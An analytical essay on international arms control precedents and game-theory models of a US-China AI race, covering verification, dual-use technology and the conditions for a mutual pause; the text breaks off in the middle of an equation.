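The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an early attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only when this system was working. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls afterwards. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition prevented it from taking effect. The danger was real for both countries, but their positions were very unequal. The plan would have opened the secretive Soviet state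 to foreign inspectors while the United States still held the only atomic bombs, and it would have stopped a Soviet bomb programme that was already under way. Moscow probably wanted its own bomb more than any control system then on offer. Either a severe transparency-security trade-off or opposed interests could explain the failure, so this case is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

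The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with a different common danger, the loss of the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Its parties agreed to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and later agreed to phase them out. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, and eventually every other country did too. The American government had estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancer to be worthwhile even if few others followed. Substitutes were becoming available, poorer countries received extra time and later money, and restrictions on trade with outsiders made it costly to stay out. Verification revealed little of military value, because states report their own production and scientists can measure CFCs in the air without inspecting factories. In 2018 such measurements showed an unexpected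 rise in emissions of one banned CFC, which researchers traced largely to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Cheating could save a country some money on foam insulation but could not give it a lasting lead over its rivals. The protocol shows that rivals can cooperate on a shared interest, but it succeeded under much easier conditions than those in a military rivalry.

### Whether opposed goals doom arms control

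The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that rivals' "hostile political goals are the priority drivers of their armaments", rather than the lack of a good agreement. It says rivals negotiate to gain advantages over the United States, and it calls the belief in non-zero-sum agreements an American ideal with predictably bad results. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official associated with the institute, concludes that opposed goals doom arms control.

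Several of these cases support him. Japan left the naval treaties when its ambitions outgrew them. The Baruch Plan failed between two countries that were becoming enemies, and no agreement survived the American effort to remove Saddam. Vaynman also accepts part of the claim, since she expects states that are certain of each other's hostility to sign no agreements. The ABM Treaty fits the suspicion that governments negotiate for advantage, although the United States was doing so too.

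The same treaty is a problem for the stronger conclusion. In May 1972 the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam in a war against the United States, and the two governments disagreed about the future of most of the world. They still signed, and the limit on defences lasted for 30 years. The INF Treaty could be consistent with Trachtenberg's claim if Gorbachev had already abandoned his predecessors' goals. But the American officials who met in Miami did not know that he had, and they argued about verification because they thought he might not have. Counting this case as a convergence of goals despite their doubt would mean inferring the two sides' interests from the treaty itself.

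The claim is more useful when applied to a particular limit than to the whole relationship. Britain and France were on the same side in the 1930s and still could not agree on inspections for their armies. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed aims in Europe and Asia, but in 1972 each preferred that neither build a national missile defence, and each could check by satellite whether the other was building one.

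## How dual-use technology changes the bargain

A national missile defence serves no civilian purpose, so neither economy lost anything when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 not to build one. AI is different because a system that helps an air force choose targets may share most of its technology with one that helps a laboratory design drugs. Limiting that technology may deprive both countries of civilian benefits, which weakens their interest in a deal. The limit may also be harder to check, because inspectors have to tell forbidden work from permitted work and may learn much else in the process.

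Dual use does not by itself rule out arms control. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian value. Shipyards build freighters as well as battleships, and rockets can carry satellites as well as warheads. Deals over such technologies differ in how much the parties give up and how much they have to show each other.

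### Guns versus butter

Economists call the choice between arms and civilian goods "guns versus butter". A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or hospitals, so even a government that doesn't much fear war gains from disarming. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that AI disarmament offers no such gain. The frontier models that could strengthen an army could also speed up science and make a country much richer, so a country that held back would lose both the military and the civilian benefits. Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament "a nonstarter", although they also think a race could lead to war.

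A small change to the earlier prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Each side still gets 3 if both hold back. But a state that races now also gets a civilian benefit *b*, whatever its rival does, so a mutual race is worth 1 + *b* and racing alone is worth 4 + *b*. If a state cares only about its own payoff, and its rival detects cheating with probability *p*, compliance pays when

3 ≥ *p*(1 + *b*) + (1 − *p*)(4 + *b*), which gives *p* ≥ (1 + *b*)/3.

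The last column repeats the calculation for states that weigh the rival's payoff half as heavily as their own.

| Civilian benefit of racing (*b*) | Gain from mutual restraint, no rivalry | Detection needed, no rivalry | Detection needed, moderate rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 33% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Like stronger rivalry, a larger civilian benefit means that a deal needs more checking. Once *b* passes 2, both states prefer a mutual race to a deal and the game becomes a deadlock, even if neither cares how well the other does. Two friendly countries could refuse to limit AI for this reason, so a refusal alone doesn't show that governments see the contest as zero-sum.

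The size of *b* depends on the limit. Goldstein and Salib are discussing disarmament, in which a country gives up advanced AI. A ceiling on new training runs would leave existing models in use, and a two-year pause would delay most of the next models' benefits rather than forfeit them. A pause would also free some of the money and electricity that data centres use. And if stronger systems might escape human control, which Goldstein and Salib also fear, racing would not reliably deliver the benefits. Their argument is strong against a permanent ban on advanced AI but considerably weaker against a temporary or narrow limit.

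Goldstein and Salib propose instead that the United States and China develop AI together. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a country that built a better one could share it with its rival and end the rival's fear of falling behind. But neither country would trust the other to share its best work. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one and fund the new lab so well that no other could match it. Each country would adapt the lab's models to its own needs, and the two would split the computing power for running them roughly equally.

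A joint lab would let both sides keep the civilian benefits, but each would still have to look for hidden projects on the other's territory, because a government could use what its researchers learned at the lab to build something better in secret. The country with more computing power would also have to give up that advantage, an uneven bargain that a state worried about relative gains would resist.

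### What inspectors need to see

Vaynman and Volpe mostly set aside these civilian incentives and study information. They ask why the transparency-security trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, determines how much harm a close look can do.

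Vaynman and Volpe score distinguishability on four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that no freighter carries, while many military drones look just like commercial ones.
- **Development pathways.** A state can hide a weapons programme more easily if it uses the same equipment and methods as civilian industry.
- **Deployment patterns.** Armed forces may keep a weapon in places, or operate it in ways, that no civilian user would.
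- **Conversion speed.** If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes a long time, other states have longer to notice.

Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can adopt it. An inspector looking for armed drones at a drone factory may also learn the weak points of surveillance drones, or how many drones the country could build in a war. If the armed forces use a technology widely, inspectors will also find it next to other equipment that the state wants to hide. If civilians use it widely, inspections bring a risk of industrial espionage. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry most about military secrets, then about commercial ones.

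Combining high and low scores gives four zones, each with its own prediction.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects. States can choose among several ways of checking. Example: long-range missiles after 1970. | Modest prospects. States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities. Example: nuclear technology. |
| **Many uses** | Modest prospects. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors can visit. Example: warships. | Worst prospects, which Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. States need close inspection but cannot tolerate it. Example: cyber weapons. |

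### What the 29 episodes show

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as vehicles for weapons, since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. The scores of five technologies changed over time, so they split each into two periods, which gave 29 episodes. Drones, for example, were easy to identify as military until about 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. For each episode, they wrote a case study, scored the technology and judged whether the history of negotiations supported their theory. They found strong support in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, neutral evidence in five and contrary evidence in none.

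States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes in which military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart, although in three of these the only agreements were ones that victors imposed on defeated countries. States reached an agreement in only four of the 11 episodes in which the uses were hard to tell apart.

The effect of integration on whether states agree is less certain. Among those 11 episodes, states reached agreements in three of the six with few uses and in one of the five with many, the dead zone. But chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical scores, since both technologies are hard to distinguish and have few military uses but many civilian ones. According to their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe looked at whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in each negotiation, then placed chemical weapons in the group with few uses and biological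 weapons in the dead zone. If both were in the dead zone, the rates of agreement would be similar, at two of six episodes there and two of five in the other group. If both were outside it, the dead zone would contain no agreements. The result therefore depends on how the researchers classified these two cases after studying how the talks had gone.

They also used a broad definition of agreement. For early drones, they rely on the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which groups of countries coordinate export controls. These rules restrict what members sell to others, but not how many drones they build. For conventional explosives, the agreements include the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Counting only the limits that great powers accepted on their own forces would give a much lower total.

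The judgements of support are also open to question. Vaynman and Volpe score hypersonic vehicles as neutral because other factors made a limit unattractive. They score motor vehicles as strong support, though their appendix reports no attempt to limit ordinary vehicles and it is hard to imagine a government wanting to. For technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses, they count very different outcomes as strong support: a missile freeze that failed, a ban without inspections on using biological weapons, and two treaties with intrusive inspections. A theory that fits all of these makes only a loose prediction about such technologies. The case studies are better evidence than the totals because they record what officials worried about at the time.

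### Missiles and anti-satellite weapons

The most informative comparison is between long-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit both. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Both countries could keep building space rockets without limit, but they would have to declare their rocket factories, announce each launch and let inspectors see the rocket before it took off. The Americans wanted these checks because the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, as US intelligence agencies had reported in 1962. The Soviet Union could have stockpiled missiles at a factory it said was supplying the space programme. It refused the inspections and the proposal failed.

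Military missiles and space rockets then became less alike. The armed forces moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, and eventually onto mobile launchers, so that they could survive an attack and be fired at short notice. Space rockets became larger, kept using liquid fuel and took days to prepare at well-known sites. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two programmes apart, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that better satellites had little to do with this. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries limited their missiles in SALT I in 1972 and again in SALT II in 1979.

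Better satellites and the Soviet Union's arrival at rough parity are both still possible explanations for SALT I's success. The appendix to *Dual Use Deception* gives some support to the parity explanation, since it reports that in 1964 Moscow wanted to avoid limits on weapons in which it expected to catch up soon. American officials were not fully committed to their own 1964 proposal because they worried that inspections of some factories would reveal the design of their warheads. That proposal also extended to production, whereas SALT I counted launchers. A rocket in a factory might have been meant to carry a warhead or a satellite, but neither country launched satellites from hardened silos, so negotiators solved part of the dual-use problem by limiting something that only the military had.

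Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s a satellite could usually do only one job, and its orbit and radio signals often revealed what that was. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but they included no provisions for checking. American officials decided their own intelligence would detect any large deployment, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others had doubts. The officials also thought neither side had much reason to cheat, since missiles could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply and effectively.

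During the 1970s satellites became more capable, and the same satellites began to serve both military and civilian users. Spacecraft also became able to manoeuvre and dock with each other, so a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. In 1978 President Carter's administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, a reusable American spacecraft then nearing completion. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian and refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove that it would never attack a satellite. They also suspected that Soviet satellites might contain hidden weapons.

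In 1984 President Reagan's administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, because many spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration said they could reveal sensitive information about American space systems and harm civilian uses of space. Another round of talks in the late 1980s also failed, while the same governments were agreeing to elaborate inspections of their missiles.

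General hostility can't explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed, because the overall rivalry was much the same for both weapons. The two countries signed SALT II in June 1979, in the same period as the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons and six months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The evidence that verification mattered also includes a private meeting in August 1977, before the talks began, at which senior American officials agreed that a ban would be extremely difficult to verify. The 1984 report is weaker evidence because it publicly defended a policy of not seeking a comprehensive ban.

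However, the two governments did not have the same interests in each limit. They were near parity in missiles, but the Soviet Union was already testing anti-satellite weapons, while the American programme of the period had no successful test until 1985. Both were coming to rely on satellites in conventional war, so each had reason to protect its own satellites and to threaten its rival's. From 1983 the Reagan administration also wanted missile defences based partly in space, which a broad ban on space weapons could have prevented. The later failures could therefore reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ways to check compliance. The dispute over the Shuttle is better evidence for Vaynman and Volpe, because the American government was then seeking a ban and could not show that its own spacecraft complied.

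### Why states accepted nuclear inspections

Nuclear technology is at least as hard to sort into military and civilian uses as space technology. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a fast chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, and a plant that can make this fuel can also enrich uranium further for use in a bomb. Countries can also extract plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used reactor fuel. An American official observed in 1967 that other countries could often locate nuclear facilities but usually could not tell what went on in them without inspections.

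The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 left countries free to run such plants. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body, check that they were not diverting material to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could accept these inspections because nuclear technology has few uses. An inspector who sees every part of a civilian nuclear programme will learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

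Their best evidence comes from West Germany. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no military concern beyond the nuclear programme. They also thought that showing the Soviet Union they had no secret bomb project would give it less reason to attack. A state complying with an AI limit might likewise want its rival to know that it was not close to a breakout.

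Officials could also limit how much inspectors saw. In 1965 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission described how inspectors might monitor a uranium enrichment plant from the perimeter of its buildings. They would measure the electricity and uranium going in and the enriched and leftover uranium coming out, so they could look for discrepancies without studying the machines inside.

The NPT is an imperfect template for limits on great powers, although *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) presents nuclear weapons policy as a satisfactory template for AI. The treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons while requiring other countries to accept inspections. President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspectors, but this did not limit American weapons. Both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of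 the bomb and, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, some scholars think they coerced weaker countries into joining. The NPT shows that states can accept intrusive checks on a dual-use technology, but it provides much less evidence that a great power would accept them on a technology in which it hoped to lead.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is a better precedent in this respect because it bans the weapons and provides for inspections in every member country. Only four countries remain outside it, and none is a great power. Its negotiators faced a difficult problem because a chemical plant can look the same from outside whether it makes poison or an ordinary product, some common chemicals such as chlorine can serve as weapons, and thousands of sites around the world needed checking.

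Western governments insisted on mandatory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors enter any site but allows the host to protect unrelated secrets, for example by locking up data or covering sensitive equipment. Many governments already inspected their own chemical companies, and the companies helped design the convention's procedures. By then the technology was also mature enough that competitors had few valuable secrets to discover. Military leaders saw benefits and few risks in the inspections, since only specialised units used chemical weapons.

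The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans an entire class of weapons, but it has no verification system because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections this would have required. The United States had already decided to end its own programme. It saw little military value in biological weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. The Soviet government had reached a different conclusion and invested heavily in a secret programme. Later negotiators tried to add verification, but biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections that might expose their research, and the effort collapsed in the early 2000s.

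Chemical and biological technology have the same scores for distinguishability and integration, so those variables cannot explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspections and the biological weapons treaty does not. Differences between the industries seem to have mattered more. Chemical companies were used to inspection and had relatively little to hide, while biotechnology companies were making rapid discoveries that competitors would have liked to see. AI companies resemble the biotechnology companies in this way, and their secrets may be worth even more.

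The biological convention is also the only treaty in the dead zone. It came about because the American government thought the Soviet Union shared its interests, and it failed to restrain the Soviet Union because their interests differed. Governments that appear to share an interest can agree to ban a technology even when nobody can check compliance, but a government may then find out too late that it misread its rival.

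### Applying the theory to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They think military AI will look much like civilian AI, with any signs of its purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need to see how a system works inside. But so many weapons and products will rely on AI that a government would fear revealing the weaknesses of all of them. They expect this problem to remain even if governments become more certain about what AI can do and agree that restraint would benefit both sides. *The Manhattan Trap* uses their two dimensions to reach a similar conclusion about arms control for AI in general.

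*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the hardest case on all of them. It argues partly that civilian and military AI are inseparable, while uranium enrichment made nuclear technology separable. The nuclear case studies contradict this, since the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. States managed to inspect nuclear technology even though they could not separate its uses at the plant. If AI is harder to control, the more convincing reasons are that it has many more uses and that governments expect far greater civilian benefits from it.

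Vaynman and Volpe also extrapolate their forecast from a set of cases that leaves out the technologies most like AI. They included only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and excluded components, the means of production and technologies that improve weapons, such as electricity. In their appendix, they give semiconductors and high-performance computers scores that place them in the dead zone, but do not count them as evidence. They explain that states had little to gain from limiting such technologies, so including them would have exaggerated the effect of dual use.

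That was a sensible precaution, but it means the 29 episodes don't test whether two states can limit a general-purpose technology when both see a serious danger in it. The exclusion also fits poorly with the treatment of early drones, which qualified as a case of agreement partly because of the Wassenaar list of export controls. That list also covers high-performance computers and some chip-making equipment.

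Allied inspections of German industry after the First World War support the pessimists. Inspectors had to make sure that Germany's 7,000 factories were not producing weapons. They tried to separate ordinary machine tools from those meant for arms, but many machines could do both, and one firm made artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment. The inspectors had to return repeatedly and without warning. Germany accepted this because it had lost the war, and neither the United States nor China would agree to such terms today.

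However, the forecast concerns military applications of AI, and a limit on frontier AI could take another form. A treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI requires inspectors to discover what each system is for. A ceiling on the size of training runs would apply whatever the purpose, so inspectors would have to find out whether a very large run was taking place, and they could begin with chips and data centres instead of code. Distinguishability would then matter much less, as it did under SALT I, which counted silos.

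A ceiling on all large training runs brings back the problem of guns and butter, because it restricts civilian models as well. It would be easier to check than a ban on military uses alone, which would preserve most of the benefits of AI but would be extremely hard to check. Governments could reduce the loss of civilian benefits by setting the ceiling high enough to affect only a few projects, or by agreeing to it for a limited time. They would still have to deal with integration, since a data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve businesses and the armed forces. The procedures that protected unrelated secrets in chemical plants might help, although AI companies would have more secrets to protect.

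Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour when they cannot regulate capabilities. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, because other countries could observe their use, but left states free to keep producing them. In the SALT agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification. Many people interpret this as a ban on attacking reconnaissance satellites, although the two countries never agreed to ban anti-satellite weapons. Under such rules, a state can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable after a cyberattack or the loss of a satellite, but not after a rival has built an AI system that gives it a decisive lead.

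## Game-theory models of an AI race between two powers

Nobody knows whether an advanced AI system could give one country a decisive lead, or how likely such a system would be to escape human control. Formal models use assumed numbers for these unknowns to work out what two self-interested rivals would do. In the main models of an AI race, two players choose between racing and holding back, the winner gets a prize, and racing may cause a catastrophe that strikes both. Some models predict a stable moratorium and others predict a race in which both sides expect to lose, because the modellers give the players different payoffs and choices.

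### How the fear of losing control can favour a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in states' own interest if they fear losing control of AI enough. Critics often say that a moratorium goes against each state's interest, because a country that stopped alone would hand the lead to its rival. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

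In the model, a state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses may still win, without that risk. Victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1 and defeat is worth 0, so *C* is the drop from defeat to catastrophe divided by the gain from defeat to victory.

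The next table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest. It uses the lower of the two levels of uncertainty about the technology that they plot. At that level, a state that races alone has an 82% chance of winning.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
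| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 3, each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so the game is a stag hunt. At *C* = 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races, because the state that pauses might still win and so prevent a catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In their fourth world, Subversion, the state in front pauses and the state behind races to overtake it. Which world the two states are in depends on *C* and on the gap between them. The same formulas give these ranges:

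| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the state behind races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The state behind is usually the obstacle to a mutual pause, since it has less chance of winning safely. It will keep to one if

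*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/σ))*q* − 1,

where *r* is the 15% risk from racing, σ is the uncertainty about the technology and *q* is the leader's chance of winning. A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. For evenly matched states, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the required *C* from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances.

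The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. They also note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. With a 5% risk, evenly matched states would need a *C* of 2.9 for a mutual pause to become stable.

The result depends more on a less visible assumption, that if both states pause, each keeps its full chance of eventually winning and the danger disappears. Both therefore prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race at any positive value of *C*, which rules out deadlock. A real moratorium might last for decades, delay the civilian benefits of AI or let the weaker state catch up. A government that expected any of these might prefer the race.

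Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high. They cite warnings from scientists, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that either Washington or Beijing would give up a lead because of it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

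### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a greater danger does not slow the race at all. His model concerns the moment at which a state could deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans do. The first state to deploy it pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the state gains *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a loss *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

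- deploy first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe, its value *V* is 25, deploying it costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 100. A state that deploys first can expect to lose 10, while a state that waits for its rival to deploy can expect to lose 20. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the expected losses are 190 and 200, so the state still does better by going first. When a catastrophe costs 100, deploying first brings an expected loss, but a smaller one than waiting, for any *V* between 12.5 and 37.5. Tan calls such a range the "suicide region". Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 extends the region's upper limit to 262.5, because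 the system must be worth far more before deploying it is profitable.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with the size of the catastrophe it fears. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, it loses 30 by waiting in the first example and 300 in the second.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. He thinks a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, is also unlikely to work unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. One of Tan's remedies is to make the winner share the prize. In the first example, the loser's share would have to be 40% to delay deployment until deploying benefited the two states together. The joint American and Chinese laboratory that Goldstein and Salib proposed would be one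 way to share the prize. Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. That might restrain a company, but no authority could collect one from the United States or China.

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, its rival will deploy a system that is just as dangerous, so waiting prevents nothing. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, a state in the first example loses 10 by deploying against a rival that would have held back, so it should hold back too. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each state does best to match the other, so two states that expect each other to deploy will race to disaster. A pause could therefore work without changing the payoffs if it changed what each side expected and gave each a way to check on the other.

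Tan partly agrees, since the leading state could put safety first if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was years from deployment. But he warns that late in the race, a state that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma

The disagreement over AI is mostly about whether a state would rather race while its rival holds back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or have both hold back, as in a stag hunt. A third possibility is the game of chicken, in which a state would race against a restrained rival but back down from one determined to race.

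*The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as a stag hunt, whereas a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon begins with a prisoner's dilemma. According to Tan, once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, the RAND game becomes one in which mutual restraint is stable. Tan attributes the difference from his own result to timing, since the states in the RAND model have not begun to race, while in his model the rival is already accelerating.

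Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt describes all AI development. A government might see competition over systems that improve its cyber operations as a prisoner's dilemma, and competition over systems that could design their own successors as a stag hunt. Its view could also change with new evidence about safety. Better methods for controlling AI would make winning less dangerous, and might turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

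The classification affects how much checking a deal needs. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a state at *C* = 1 is tempted to cheat. If detection leads to a mutual race, its rival needs about a 24% chance of catching it to deter cheating. At *C* = 3, the state has no incentive to cheat a partner that complies, so to comply itself it only has to believe that the partner is about as likely as not to hold back.

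### What each side knows about the other

Game theorists have also studied how restraint depends on what rivals can observe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies rather than states, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and danger arises only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

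Fudenberg and Koh compare a race at full speed with "pacing", in which both companies advance only as fast as safety research. Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own progress, β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Pacing can last if the danger of racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). A race can last if the danger is at most (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, companies always race when the danger is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, either pacing or racing can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Above 1, pacing can last but unconditional racing cannot.

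In this model, stronger rivalry can make restraint easier. Suppose the danger is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, so that each company's progress does more harm to the other, pacing becomes possible at a danger of 0.25 instead of 0.5. When the two sides' advances mostly cancel out, a joint race brings them little except danger. A contest over market share or military advantage can therefore be almost zero-sum and still give both sides a strong reason to slow down together. The companies in the model care only about their own profits and survival, unlike a state that values its rival's losses for their own sake. A race also remains possible under stronger rivalry, because the upper limit stays at 1.

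In the middle range, the threat of a future race sustains pacing, so a company must be able to see when its rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A longer delay lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing fails once the delay passes a certain length, but if the danger is high enough, pacing holds at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could reveal internal progress to outside evaluators. A government could hide a project more thoroughly than a company can, so the problem would probably be worse between states.

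Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers companies that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high relative to profits, each wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If they cannot observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition. Each continues in the hope that the other will stop first, so both can go on adding to the danger even when they want the same outcome.

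Learning a rival's capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can sacrifice safety for speed while racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. It compares cases in which states' capabilities are unknown, known only to themselves or known to everyone. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close have more reason to sacrifice safety. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly changes the chance of victory.

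The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know whether a rival is keeping to the slower pace, while the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model learn how strong their rival is. An inspector who counts chips to verify a ceiling would probably reveal both. Inspections that start before a deal is secure could therefore speed up a race between close rivals, even though they would support the deal once it was in force.

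The degree of hostility also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. In Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, the state that is behind instead takes risks to overtake a careful leader, because the winner takes all and the loser has nothing to protect.

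### An agreement that runs out of time

None of these models puts a price on inspections and follows an agreement month by month. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does both. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when the United States and China could sustain a pause like the one in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Each gets the following payoffs before paying for monitoring:

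| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these numbers by assuming that survival is worth 1 to each country and full control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a race 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0.

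A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection, *p*, satisfies

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*),

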